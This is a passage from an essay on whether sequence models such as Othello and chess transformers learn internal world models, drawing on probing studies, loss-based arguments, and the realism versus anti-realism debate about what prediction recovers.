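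A model that sees the current state can look up each transition separately, so a rule that connects left with right doesn't lower its training loss. Such a rule may become useful if the model has to combine several actions internally. However, models trained this way never learned that repeating an action a certain number of times leads back to the start. With paths of two actions, accuracy also fell from 95 to 49 percent when a transition could be inferred only through another withheld transition, although paths of four actions restored it to 95 percent.

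Small language models also learned family relations better when their training sentences left out the intermediate step. Models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which don't name the parent, reached 73 percent accuracy on unseen grandparent facts, compared with about 1 percent for models trained on sentences that named the parent.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) instead adds a term to the training objective that rewards a network for predicting its own next internal state. Some video models may not need such changes. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that five of six models reproduced all three levels of physical behaviour tested when given two seconds of preceding video, although their training loss contained nothing specific to physics.

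### Looking for the board inside the network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on Othello and on variants with different rules, and could read the state of each square from the networks' activations with linear probes. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. In networks that had learned two variants, a probe fitted to one variant could be used to change the represented board in the other almost as well.

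This is good evidence that the networks use the board to choose the next move, which tests on new tasks can't show. It is consistent with the poor results on the inductive bias probe, since a network can use the board to choose moves without relying on it when learning a new task.

Results from chess are less encouraging. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on chess games and then played against them, choosing legal moves that made an illegal reply as likely as possible. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17 percent of games when its opponent played the legal moves the model rated most likely, and in 97 percent when the opponent was trying to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 models made such errors, and in most of them the board state that probes could read had no causal role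 in the predicted moves. The two studies are hard to compare, because Chawla and colleagues altered all eight layers of their networks at once, while Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer.

### Distinctions that do not change the loss

A training objective rewards a distinction only if making it lowers the loss. If two situations have the same probabilities for what comes next, the best prediction is the same for both, so a model that treats them as identical can reach the same minimum loss as one that distinguishes them. For example, when Othello players move at random, two boards with the same legal moves have the same probabilities for the next move. Similarly, distinguishing a light planet from a heavier one on the same orbit does not lower the loss.

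Boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later. But a transformer can process the whole list of moves again at every step, so it doesn't have to work out the full board until the differences affect which moves are allowed. An LSTM has to keep any information it will need later in its internal state. This may be why the LSTM did better on the track, although it had no clear advantage in Othello.

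Networks learn some features they don't need for the next prediction. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traced this to two causes in an Othello transformer. Later predictions draw on internal numbers from earlier steps, so the loss on later moves also shapes those numbers. The network also applies the same weights at every step, so a calculation that is useful at one step also runs at others. Probes could read squares that didn't affect the next move, but less reliably than squares that did. These squares are a less extreme example than the planet's mass, because they can affect later moves, while the mass hardly affects any prediction during training.

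### Whether there is more to recover than predictions

Scientific realists hold that successful theories describe the world as it really is, including the parts nobody can observe. Like Huh and colleagues, a realist can hope that enough varied tasks will force a network to learn the true structure. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It trained networks on tasks about the locations of cities, such as working out distances or angles. Networks trained on a single task represented the cities in varying ways, while those trained on two arranged them more regularly.

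But varied data can make a law recoverable without leading a network to learn it. The simulated orbits varied enough to rule out a spring-like pull, and Detkov and Thomson's training data implied every withheld transition, yet networks trained in the ordinary way still learned neither Newton's law nor the rules. The additional tasks would help only if the law lowered the loss on them and a substitute, such as fitting ellipses, did not.

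An anti-realist can reply that prediction is all there is to recover. Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, take this view seriously, though they ultimately defend realism. They imagine Newton failing to find his law but applying machine learning to astronomical data. Inside the machine he might have found numerical relationships that filled hundreds of printed pages. The machine could use this version of gravity even though he could not. If its predictions were as good as those from Newton's law, an anti-realist would say that nothing was missing.

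One objection is that an astronomer who knows the law of force can immediately apply it to another solar system. The anti-realist answers that predictions for that system need only the relation between its inputs and outputs. Hooker and Hooker accept that such arguments don't settle the matter. They defend realism by arguing that understanding what the world consists of has value in itself. They leave open whether an intelligible theory is just one that suits human minds, since a Martian might be comfortable with the hundreds of pages.

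The orbit experiment makes the objection stronger than Hooker and Hooker allow. Their anti-realist assumes that the machine already predicts well whatever anyone wants to know, but the transformer predicted positions well and forces badly, even after receiving examples of forces. An anti-realist can treat force as one more thing to predict and collect more examples, but someone with Newton's law needs very few. That is a reason to want the law even if prediction is the only aim of science, though it doesn't show that the law is a true description of the world.
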